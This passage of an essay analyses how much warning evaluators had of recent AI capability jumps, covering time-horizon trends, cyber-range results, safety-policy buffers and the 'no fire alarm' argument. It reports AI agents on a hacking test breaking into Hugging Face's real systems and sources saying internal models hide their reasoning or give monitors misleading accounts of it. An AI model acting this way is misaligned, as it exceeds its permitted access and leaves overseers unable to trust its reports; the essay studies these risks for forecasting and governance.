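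That figure is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which put the model anywhere from two months behind the trend to more than 21 months ahead of it. METR had only 19 tasks that it thought would take a person longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably.

With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis can change the results a great deal. METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without the tasks it had published, which a developer might have trained on. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, which would leave almost no jump. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, so the model may instead have been very good at a few of them.

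In another experiment, METR's analyst altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, and the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the curve was steeper and dropped to 50% at a shorter task length. Improvement on short tasks could therefore make a jump look smaller.

The human times are rough too. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks whose length it estimated without timing anyone, the factor is about four.

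### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A test is *saturated* when the best models do so well on it that it can no longer distinguish between them. METR's original task set was close to saturated by early 2026. According to METR's February 2026 progress report, most of the tasks that determined the horizons took people eight hours or less, and none took more than 30 hours.

According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR added the last point to its original chart, for Claude Mythos, in May 2026. The new results came in November. In between, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, which Mascellino (2026) covered at the end of June in *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*, and then released GPT-6 Astra. People who relied on the chart went six months without a new data point, while horizons were apparently doubling every three or four months.

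Longer tasks are slow and expensive to prepare. If two people each attempt 50 tasks that take 32 hours, METR has to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work, over a year and a half of one person's time. If the best models' horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it could pass 32 hours before METR has all the results.

Many long tasks also lack an answer that a program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers grade them. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard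 to establish. A scale with only a few grades also makes trends hard to extrapolate.

Cotra suspects that the idea of a time horizon may break down. A year-long project, unlike a one-hour debugging job, usually consists of many smaller jobs that several people can usefully share. If AI agents could do 80-hour tasks consistently, one agent might divide a project of any size into parts for others to do. The measured horizon could then rise sharply without any unusual improvement in the underlying model. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project well might itself be a two-month task.

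### Cotra's two forecasts

On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast the best time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because recent progress might have been faster than the trend, she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a value between about 15 and 40 hours. If she had fully trusted the 2025 rate of one doubling every 135 days, she would have forecast about 38 hours.

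Seven weeks later, after seeing the results for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her earlier guess had been much too conservative. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was over 100 hours, though she doubted that METR could build enough long tasks of a similar kind to measure it.

METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours. If that figure is taken at face value, her January forecast was excellent and her revision was a mistake. At a doubling every 3.6 months, 27 hours would become about 35 hours by the end of December, which is within her January range and about five and a half months of progress short of 100 hours.

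But Cotra was forecasting performance on the old tasks, and METR had since changed them. Working backwards from 27 hours at the same rate gives a horizon of about 4 hours on the new set for the best model in early February. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the old set, which suggests the new set may be roughly three times as strict. If so, the January forecast of 24 hours corresponds to about 8 on the new tasks, and the March revision to 100 hours corresponds to about 33. The January forecast then looks far too low and the March revision about right.

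The conversion is a rough guess, since it assumes steady growth and depends on the very uncertain figure for Opus 4.6. A good conversion would need several models that METR had tested on both sets. Until somebody publishes such a comparison, the best conclusion is that Cotra was right in one of the two months, but it isn't clear which. Evaluators could avoid this problem by running a few older models on every new test before they retire the old one.

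### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic offered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking ability a leap. Epoch AI examined the public evidence two months later in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws in programs, which means writing attacks that use them, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

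This is the best-supported jump among the recent cases, though it is tiny by the standards of AI Impacts, which looked for gains worth at least ten years of progress. It still meant that attacks that people who repair software might have expected in November were possible in April.

The split between the two skills also shows how much the choice of test matters. An evaluator who tracked only how many flaws each model found could have reported ordinary progress. Epoch AI compared the model with an earlier trend, but only after the release, when people already knew which skill Anthropic was worried about. A forecast for exploitation published in March would have been stronger evidence.

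Anthropic knew about the ability before it let anyone else use the model, since the ability was its reason for the restrictions. Discovering an ability in a finished model is different from predicting it, and the selected organisations got some time to repair their software only after the jump had happened.

### The network that was supposed to last

AISI tests hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, but GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*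 (2026).

Constantin (2026) gives further figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Eleven successes in eleven attempts imply a true success rate above about 76%, at 95% confidence. Sol's failures are less informative, since its true rate could have been as high as 26% if it had ten attempts. Even so, the change was very large for models released only a few months apart.

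The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and an error in the set-up gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. However, the models had to find their own route, and they built or repaired tools as they went, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

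Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." This shows that well-informed evaluators were surprised, but "a lot longer" can't be converted into months. AISI could have made its expectation testable by estimating how long the attack would take a skilled person. It had earlier estimated that the leading models' hacking horizon was about 14 hours with a large token budget, and was doubling about every three months. If the attack would take a skilled person 100 hours, AISI could have forecast that models would reach an even chance of success in roughly eight and a half months.

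Counting the steps a model completed might have given some warning. A score of zero for the whole attack hides how far the model got, much as exact-match scoring hides progress on long answers. If an attack has 30 steps that must all succeed, raising the chance of success at each step from 90% to 99% raises the overall success rate from about 4% to 74%.

Models made partial progress of this kind on AISI's easier ranges. AISI compared seven models released up to February 2026 and found steady gains as they used more computing power, and Mythos Preview succeeded completely in April. By then anyone could have predicted that models would soon threaten better-defended networks, but not the date, because the harder network did not yet exist.

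Timing was the other difficulty. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security company SpecterOps. If AISI began after its April result, it can't have finished before about September, when GPT-6 Astra was already setting records in mathematics. A series of measurements from the spring and summer would have given a far more useful warning than a score for Sol obtained when its successor was ready for testing.

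Once every run succeeds, the success rate can't rise, but cost and time can still fall. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 40% of the money and 36% of the time that GPT-6 Astra did. Its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. These are now the figures to follow for estimating how many attackers could afford such an attack.

### A full score and a broad index

One mathematics test went from very hard to saturated in 14 months. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the technology news site QbitAI.

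The average gain was 6.6 percentage points a month. Another month at that rate would give a score of 104%, so the trend had to end whatever happened to the models' mathematical ability. The two endpoints also can't show whether the rise was steady or came with one or two models.

The test did give observers something to measure from the start, as Fermi had. A score of 5% would mean two or three solutions on a set of 50 problems.

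The *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids the ceiling by combining many benchmarks. It gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the results. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones can still distinguish between models. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index has no unit that people can interpret, unlike METR's hours of human work.

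The best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. GPT-6 Astra held the record at 169 until 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. At the earlier pace, a five-point gain would take a little over four months, so if the two models came out two months apart, Fable 5.2 was about two months ahead. Epoch AI judged that Fable 5.2 had beaten the earlier trend, and reported about a week later that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it.

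In the autumn when AI breached the hardest simulated network, the broadest public index departed from its trend by only a few months. An index that averages many skills can fail to show a leap in one of them. A government that followed only the index would have had little reason to think network security needed urgent attention.

### Does the size of a jump depend on the scale?

A serious objection to all these comparisons is that AI capability has no true unit, as length has the metre. Nobody knows whether going from 20% to 30% on a test takes the same improvement as going from 80% to 90%, or whether either gain corresponds to a fixed amount of "ability". The scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

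Expressing jumps in months helps, because a month is a real unit, but the observer still has to decide how to extend the trend. Suppose the best horizon was 1.25 hours one year and 5 hours the next, and a model released two and a half months later reaches 12 hours. The model is five months ahead if the observer assumes that the horizon doubles every six months, but 20 months ahead if the observer assumes that it grows by 3.75 hours a year. An exponential curve has fitted METR's past data well, which is a good reason to prefer it, but Moss's four curves show how much freedom the observer still has.

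Nguyen and Fithian found a range of task lengths where the scale misleads. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore enable a model to do tasks across that whole range, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

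Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's on all 12 scoring measures they used. It mainly changes the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4, so it does little to explain away the gains of 2026. But METR's newest tasks are longer than any in that analysis, and there may be other flat stretches among them. An observer would see the horizon jump on a flat stretch, but the jump would mean little. On an unusually steep stretch, the horizon would seem to stall while the models kept improving, and missing that improvement would be a more dangerous mistake.

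The objection matters much less when there is a practical threshold. A company with a network like Zero Energy needs to know whether a model can break in and what the attack costs, which can be measured in dollars. It doesn't need to know how many units of ability separate GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra. The same holds for a laboratory that wants to know whether a model can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure. Whichever scale is used, the ability was absent in testing with one model and present with the next.

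A threshold can't entirely replace a scale, though, because only a finer measure, such as the number of steps completed on a cyber range, can show that AI systems are getting close to the threshold.

### Who had notice?

The table counts an observer as having notice only if they had a specific reason to expect the result before the model was finished. Developers test models that outsiders never see, so they may have had notice in more cases than the public record shows.

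| Case | What was predicted, and by whom | What happened | Who had notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour horizon by August 2025 | Greenblatt had thought it possible | It came about six months later | Nobody needed it in August; a false alarm for that date |
| Horizon in November 2026 | About 9 hours on METR's March 2025 trend; about 23 at the 2025 rate | Up to 27 hours, on harder tasks | Anyone who updated the trend during 2025 |
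| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 6.5 hours on the long-run trend | About 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 | Unclear, as there may have been no jump |
| Horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours in January, then over 100 in March, by Cotra | Up to 27 hours by November, on harder tasks | The public had a forecast, but the change of tasks prevents a verdict |
| Mythos Preview exploiting software flaws, April 2026 | Slower progress, on the earlier trend | About seven months ahead, by Epoch AI's estimate | No outside observer; Anthropic found the ability before release |
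| Zero Energy, autumn 2026 | AISI expected it to hold for much longer | GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs | Evaluators and the public had a general warning from April, without a date |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | No dated forecast to compare | From about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months | Anyone who followed the scores could see that models had begun to solve it |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, November 2026 | About 171, at 14 points a year from GPT-6 Astra's 169 | 174 | The public, to within a few months |

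## Calculating how much warning is left

An observer who knows how fast an ability is growing can estimate how much warning an alarm would give. The estimate depends on five numbers, and a developer can change most of them.

### From an alarm to a number of months

Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at a certain level, and a developer sets an alarm at a lower one. The distance between the two levels is the *safety buffer*. If the danger begins at a time horizon of 40 hours and the alarm goes off at 10, the buffer is two doublings.

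The elicitation gap shrinks the buffer. If a model that scored 10 hours could have reached 20 with better prompts and tools, only one doubling is left when the alarm goes off. Multiplying the remaining doublings by the doubling time gives the remaining warning in months.

Some of those months are lost before anyone can respond. A model may pass the alarm level the day after a test, and then nobody will notice until the next test. The result also has to reach the people who must act on it. So:

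warning time = (safety buffer − elicitation gap) × doubling time − testing interval − reporting delay

or, in symbols,

*W* = (*B* − *G*) × *D* − *I* − *R*

This example uses illustrative figures of a two-doubling buffer, a one-doubling gap, and tests every three months. If the ability doubles every seven months, the warning time is 7 − 3 = 4 months, before any reporting delay. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the latest rate on METR's software tasks, the warning time is 0.6 months, or about 18 days. The doubling time has roughly halved, but the warning time has fallen by 85% because the tests are still three months apart. In the faster case, a one-month reporting delay would make the warning time negative, so the ability would reach the dangerous level before the people who could respond had been told.

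These figures assume the worst timing. On average, a model passes the alarm level halfway between two tests, which gives 2.1 months of warning at the faster rate. But the assumed gap of one doubling may be too small. The sevenfold difference that AISI found between small and large token budgets is a gap of 2.8 doublings, more than the whole buffer. With a gap that large, the model would already be past the dangerous level when its score reached the alarm level, however often the developer tested it.

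The formula also assumes steady growth. If a new model is several months ahead of trend, the warning time shrinks by that many months. A jump of about seven months, like Claude Mythos Preview's at exploiting software flaws, reduces 4 months of warning to −3, and 0.6 months to −6.4. The −6.4 overstates how late the alarm would be, because a single jump can take a model past both the alarm level and the dangerous level, and the next test would reveal both. The developer would find out at most three months late, plus the reporting delay. It could avoid most of that delay by testing each new model before anyone used it, instead of testing on a fixed schedule.

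### Which months are cheapest to gain?

The table starts from the same example with a reporting delay of one month, and changes one number at a time.

| Change | Warning if the ability doubles every 7 months | Warning if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 months | −0.4 months |
| Report results at once | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Test every month | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Halve the elicitation gap | 6.5 | 1.4 |
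| Set the alarm one doubling lower | 10.0 | 3.2 |

The reporting delay is the easiest to reduce, because reducing it takes no new experiments. It can be very short. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which warned that GPT-6 Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, appeared the day after the company reached that conclusion.

Testing more often takes staff time and computing power, and hurried tests may miss more of what a model can do. Halving the elicitation gap is harder, since nobody knows exactly how large it is. Developers could also lengthen the doubling time. Delayed neutrons lengthened it for Fermi's team, but AI developers would have to choose to slow down.

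Setting the alarm lower gains the most time and looks free, but it brings precautions forward and raises more false alarms. A developer can calculate how low the alarm would have to be by adding the time it needs to prepare, *P*, and solving for the buffer:

*B* = *G* + (*I* + *R* + *P*)/*D*

To leave six months to prepare, the developer needs a buffer of 2.4 doublings at the slower rate or 3.8 at the faster one. Also allowing for a jump of seven months would take 5.7 doublings at the faster rate, which puts the alarm at about one fiftieth of the dangerous level. In the example with a dangerous level of 40 hours, the alarm would go off at a horizon of 45 minutes. The best models had already passed that horizon in March 2025, and by now most people would be ignoring the alarm.

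### What developers have promised

In 2023, METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy, in which a developer states which abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do as its models approach them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published one.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, nearly put numbers into the formula. It required tests after every fourfold increase in *effective compute* (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of post-training improvements. It also set a sixfold buffer, so fourfold growth between tests could, in the worst case, leave only a factor of 1.5 before the dangerous level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its current policy, uses an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in an ordinary year. At that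 rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of 1.5 in a little over two months, and any elicitation gap would shorten the warning further.

The company struggled to keep to these terms. Its public record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists the lapses it had found by October 2024. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one field, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and it acknowledged that its methods couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions later.

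Anthropic then dropped the sixfold figure and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of testing well. By the formula, the change reduces the warning by three months in the worst case, so better tests must shrink the elicitation gap enough to make up for that. If abilities double every seven months, the gap must shrink by 0.43 doublings, a factor of about 1.3. If they double every 3.6 months, it must shrink by 0.83 doublings, a factor of about 1.8. The change was therefore easier to justify in 2024 than it would be now.

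In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. That 30-day deadline runs from when Anthropic makes the determination, not from when it finishes the model. Thirty days is also longer than the 18 days of warning in the faster example.

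Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has the clearest account of how an alarm should work. The company defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards, and sets alert thresholds below them. These thresholds are meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. In the formula's terms, the buffer has to last longer than the time between tests. The company may test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up, and it tries to give models the scaffolding and computing power that a real attacker would use. But it does not say how large the buffer is. It also ties the full assessment to a model's first external release, although it runs lighter checks on later versions during development.

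OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development too. Reaching High can therefore serve as a warning that Critical may follow. In hacking, OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and found in August that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, so the warning came about six months ahead. The true interval may have been shorter, because OpenAI may have treated the earlier model as High out of caution, before it had reached that level.

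| Developer | Alarm | Buffer | When it tests | Allowance for better elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds, without a separate lower alarm | No figure; sixfold until 2024 | Risk Reports every three to six months, with extra analyses for much riskier models | A general promise of significant effort |
| Google DeepMind | Alert thresholds below the critical levels | Yes, but no published size | Before a new leading model's first external release, and after substantial changes | Scaffolding and computing power suited to each threat |
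| OpenAI | High, then Critical | The distance from High to Critical, without a figure | No fixed calendar interval | Tested Astra with looser restrictions than ordinary users get |

Nobody could calculate a warning time from these documents, because none of the companies states how large its buffer is. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticizes the framework for barely discussing how OpenAI will run its tests or how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

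Some thresholds would also be hard to use as alarms even if they included a number. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of AI progress. A company that waited to observe a doubled pace would detect the change only after it had happened. Under its policy, Anthropic can also act on an expected doubling, and it suggests that earlier thresholds that are easier to measure might be sensible.

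### Warning for whom?

All these calculations give a different answer for each observer, because the reporting delay depends on who is waiting for the report.

In October 2015, for example, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, five games to nil in a private match at DeepMind. The researchers had been playing successive versions against one another and against older programs, so they could watch its strength increase. The public heard about the match nearly four months later, in January 2016, when many experts still thought a win over a professional was about a decade away. Go players then studied the October games, and many concluded that Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, would beat the program easily. But they were judging an intermediate system that DeepMind kept improving for five more months, and in March AlphaGo beat Lee four games to one.

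The public is in a similar position with today's unreleased models, since it sometimes sees what they produce before it sees the models themselves. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Anyone who read the proof could infer that Anthropic had a model much stronger than its public ones, at least in mathematics, but not how good it was at hacking.

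Outsiders may soon see even less. According to Mills, people at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to reserve future leading models for internal use. This might keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but independent researchers can't test a model freely until it is released, so for them the reporting delay could become indefinite. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

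Some outside evaluators now have much better access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies let METR test their most capable internal models, and METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for releases. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. In November OpenAI announced agreements with embedded assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

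These arrangements shorten the delay for the evaluators more than for everyone else. If an evaluator learns of a dangerous ability on Monday and the company asks for a month to prepare, the public still waits a month. Thorough outside reviews also take time. METR (2026) published its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report more than two months later, on 8 May. If abilities double every 3.6 months, they would have grown by about half in that time.

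Even with better access, evaluators may not understand what they see. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. An evaluator who relied on that account would unknowingly have a larger elicitation gap.

Reporting laws give governments some information. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of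 death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations.

None of these deadlines is designed to give warning of a capability jump. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, and a model can gain a dangerous ability without causing an incident. The European notice depends on computing power, which is a poor guide to what a particular model can do. The Californian summaries are the closest to a warning, but because they are quarterly, they can lengthen the delay by up to three months, which is more than the time left in the faster example.

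### Why people ignore smoke

Even people who receive a warning in time may not act on it. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded to the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors told to ignore it, 10% responded. In five of eight groups made up of three real students, nobody did anything, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

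In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky used this experiment to argue that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence. The students had plenty of evidence, but each tried to look calm while checking how the others reacted, and saw only other people looking calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. It works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for walking out.

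Yudkowsky expected many signs that advanced AI was approaching, but no clear warning that it was close. One reason was that experts judge how far away an invention is by how hard their own work feels, and the work can feel just as hard two years before success as fifty years before. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Both men later had excellent measurements, but when they made these estimates they did not yet know what to measure.

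He also argued that people can always explain away a milestone, because the first impressive tasks AI masters tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned partly that AI was improving and partly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. AlphaGo impressed Yudkowsky more because its methods were more general, but he admitted he did not know how many years of notice it gave.

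His evidence that experts lacked a working model of progress was partly anecdotal. At a conference, he asked a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One predicted that AI would not reach 80% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then 50 to 60%, and within months a new method had reached about 70%.

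He also cited a survey of 352 researchers, who gave AI an even chance of being able to do every task within 44 years, and every occupation within 121 years. These answers conflict, since occupations consist of tasks. But the conflict may be weaker evidence of the researchers' ignorance than he thought. Those who gave the later date had first answered questions about a series of increasingly difficult occupations, and may have pushed the last date back to stay consistent.

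A forecast can give no sign that a breakthrough is close, even just before it happens. Suppose the breakthrough depends on one missing idea, and each month somebody has a 5% chance of finding it. The expected wait is 20 months, however long the search has already gone on. After two years without success, it is still 20 months. This model fits research that depends on a new insight better than it fits an ability that grows along a measured trend. Forecasts of METR's time horizons, for example, do get more urgent as the horizons grow, even if people disagree about the dates.

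### Can people build the alarm?

The best reply to Yudkowsky starts from his own point that a fire alarm works by convention. If the evidence doesn't have to be overwhelming, people can choose a somewhat arbitrary sign in advance, agree on what to do when they see it, and practise, as schools do with fire drills. AI companies try to do this through their frontier safety policies. When a model reaches a threshold, nobody has to be the first to say that the situation is serious, because the company has already said what the threshold means.

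These policies cover particular abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. Yudkowsky was writing about general intelligence, for which there may never be an agreed test, so the reply addresses only part of his argument. He also challenged anyone who proposed an alarm to say how much time would be left when it went off and which projects should start only then. The policies partly specify those projects, but without published buffers they give no way to calculate how much time would be left.

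Two decisions in 2026 show how much depends on what a company does when it is unsure whether a model has reached a threshold.

On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Its framework requires stronger safeguards during development at that level. Without waiting for proof, the company suspended work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model with tools.

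OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. The reasons given are the warning about Astra and a recent incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), AI agents taking a hacking test had broken into Hugging Face's systems, though Astra was not one of them. The same document links the two-week pause to this incident. The break-in may therefore have done more than the warning threshold to stop the training, while the warning led directly to the suspended work and extra monitoring on Astra.

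The warning changed decisions, but not for long. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, and released it on 3 September, 27 days after the public alarm. By then it had trained the model to refuse more harmful requests and had limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. The alarm gave OpenAI time before the release, but probably none before Astra gained Critical-level abilities, which it seems to have had already during the August tests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later in September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any leading reinforcement learning run before continuing it, but the company was still writing the rules.

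Anthropic faced a similar uncertainty in February with Claude Opus 4.6. It judged that the model had not reached one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic released the model, but it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

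The judgement may have been correct, and a survey of people who use a model every day is evidence. But when OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, it acted as if it had. Anthropic responded to a similar doubt by writing a report, and did not stop or delay the release despite the sign that its tests no longer worked.

Two weeks later, Anthropic published its rewritten policy. The 2023 version had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The new version no longer commits it to meet its full safety recommendations regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the world might end up less safe. It now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two cases, when it has a clear lead or when it has strong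 evidence that all its relevant competitors can show they have contained the risk. It says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

This is a reasonable worry for a single company, but it leaves each developer waiting to see what the others will do, like the people in the smoke-filled room. A threshold that only one developer recognises can't solve that problem. Pachocki's proposal for common limits on training is an attempt to give all the leading developers the same threshold, but they had not agreed to it by the end of November.
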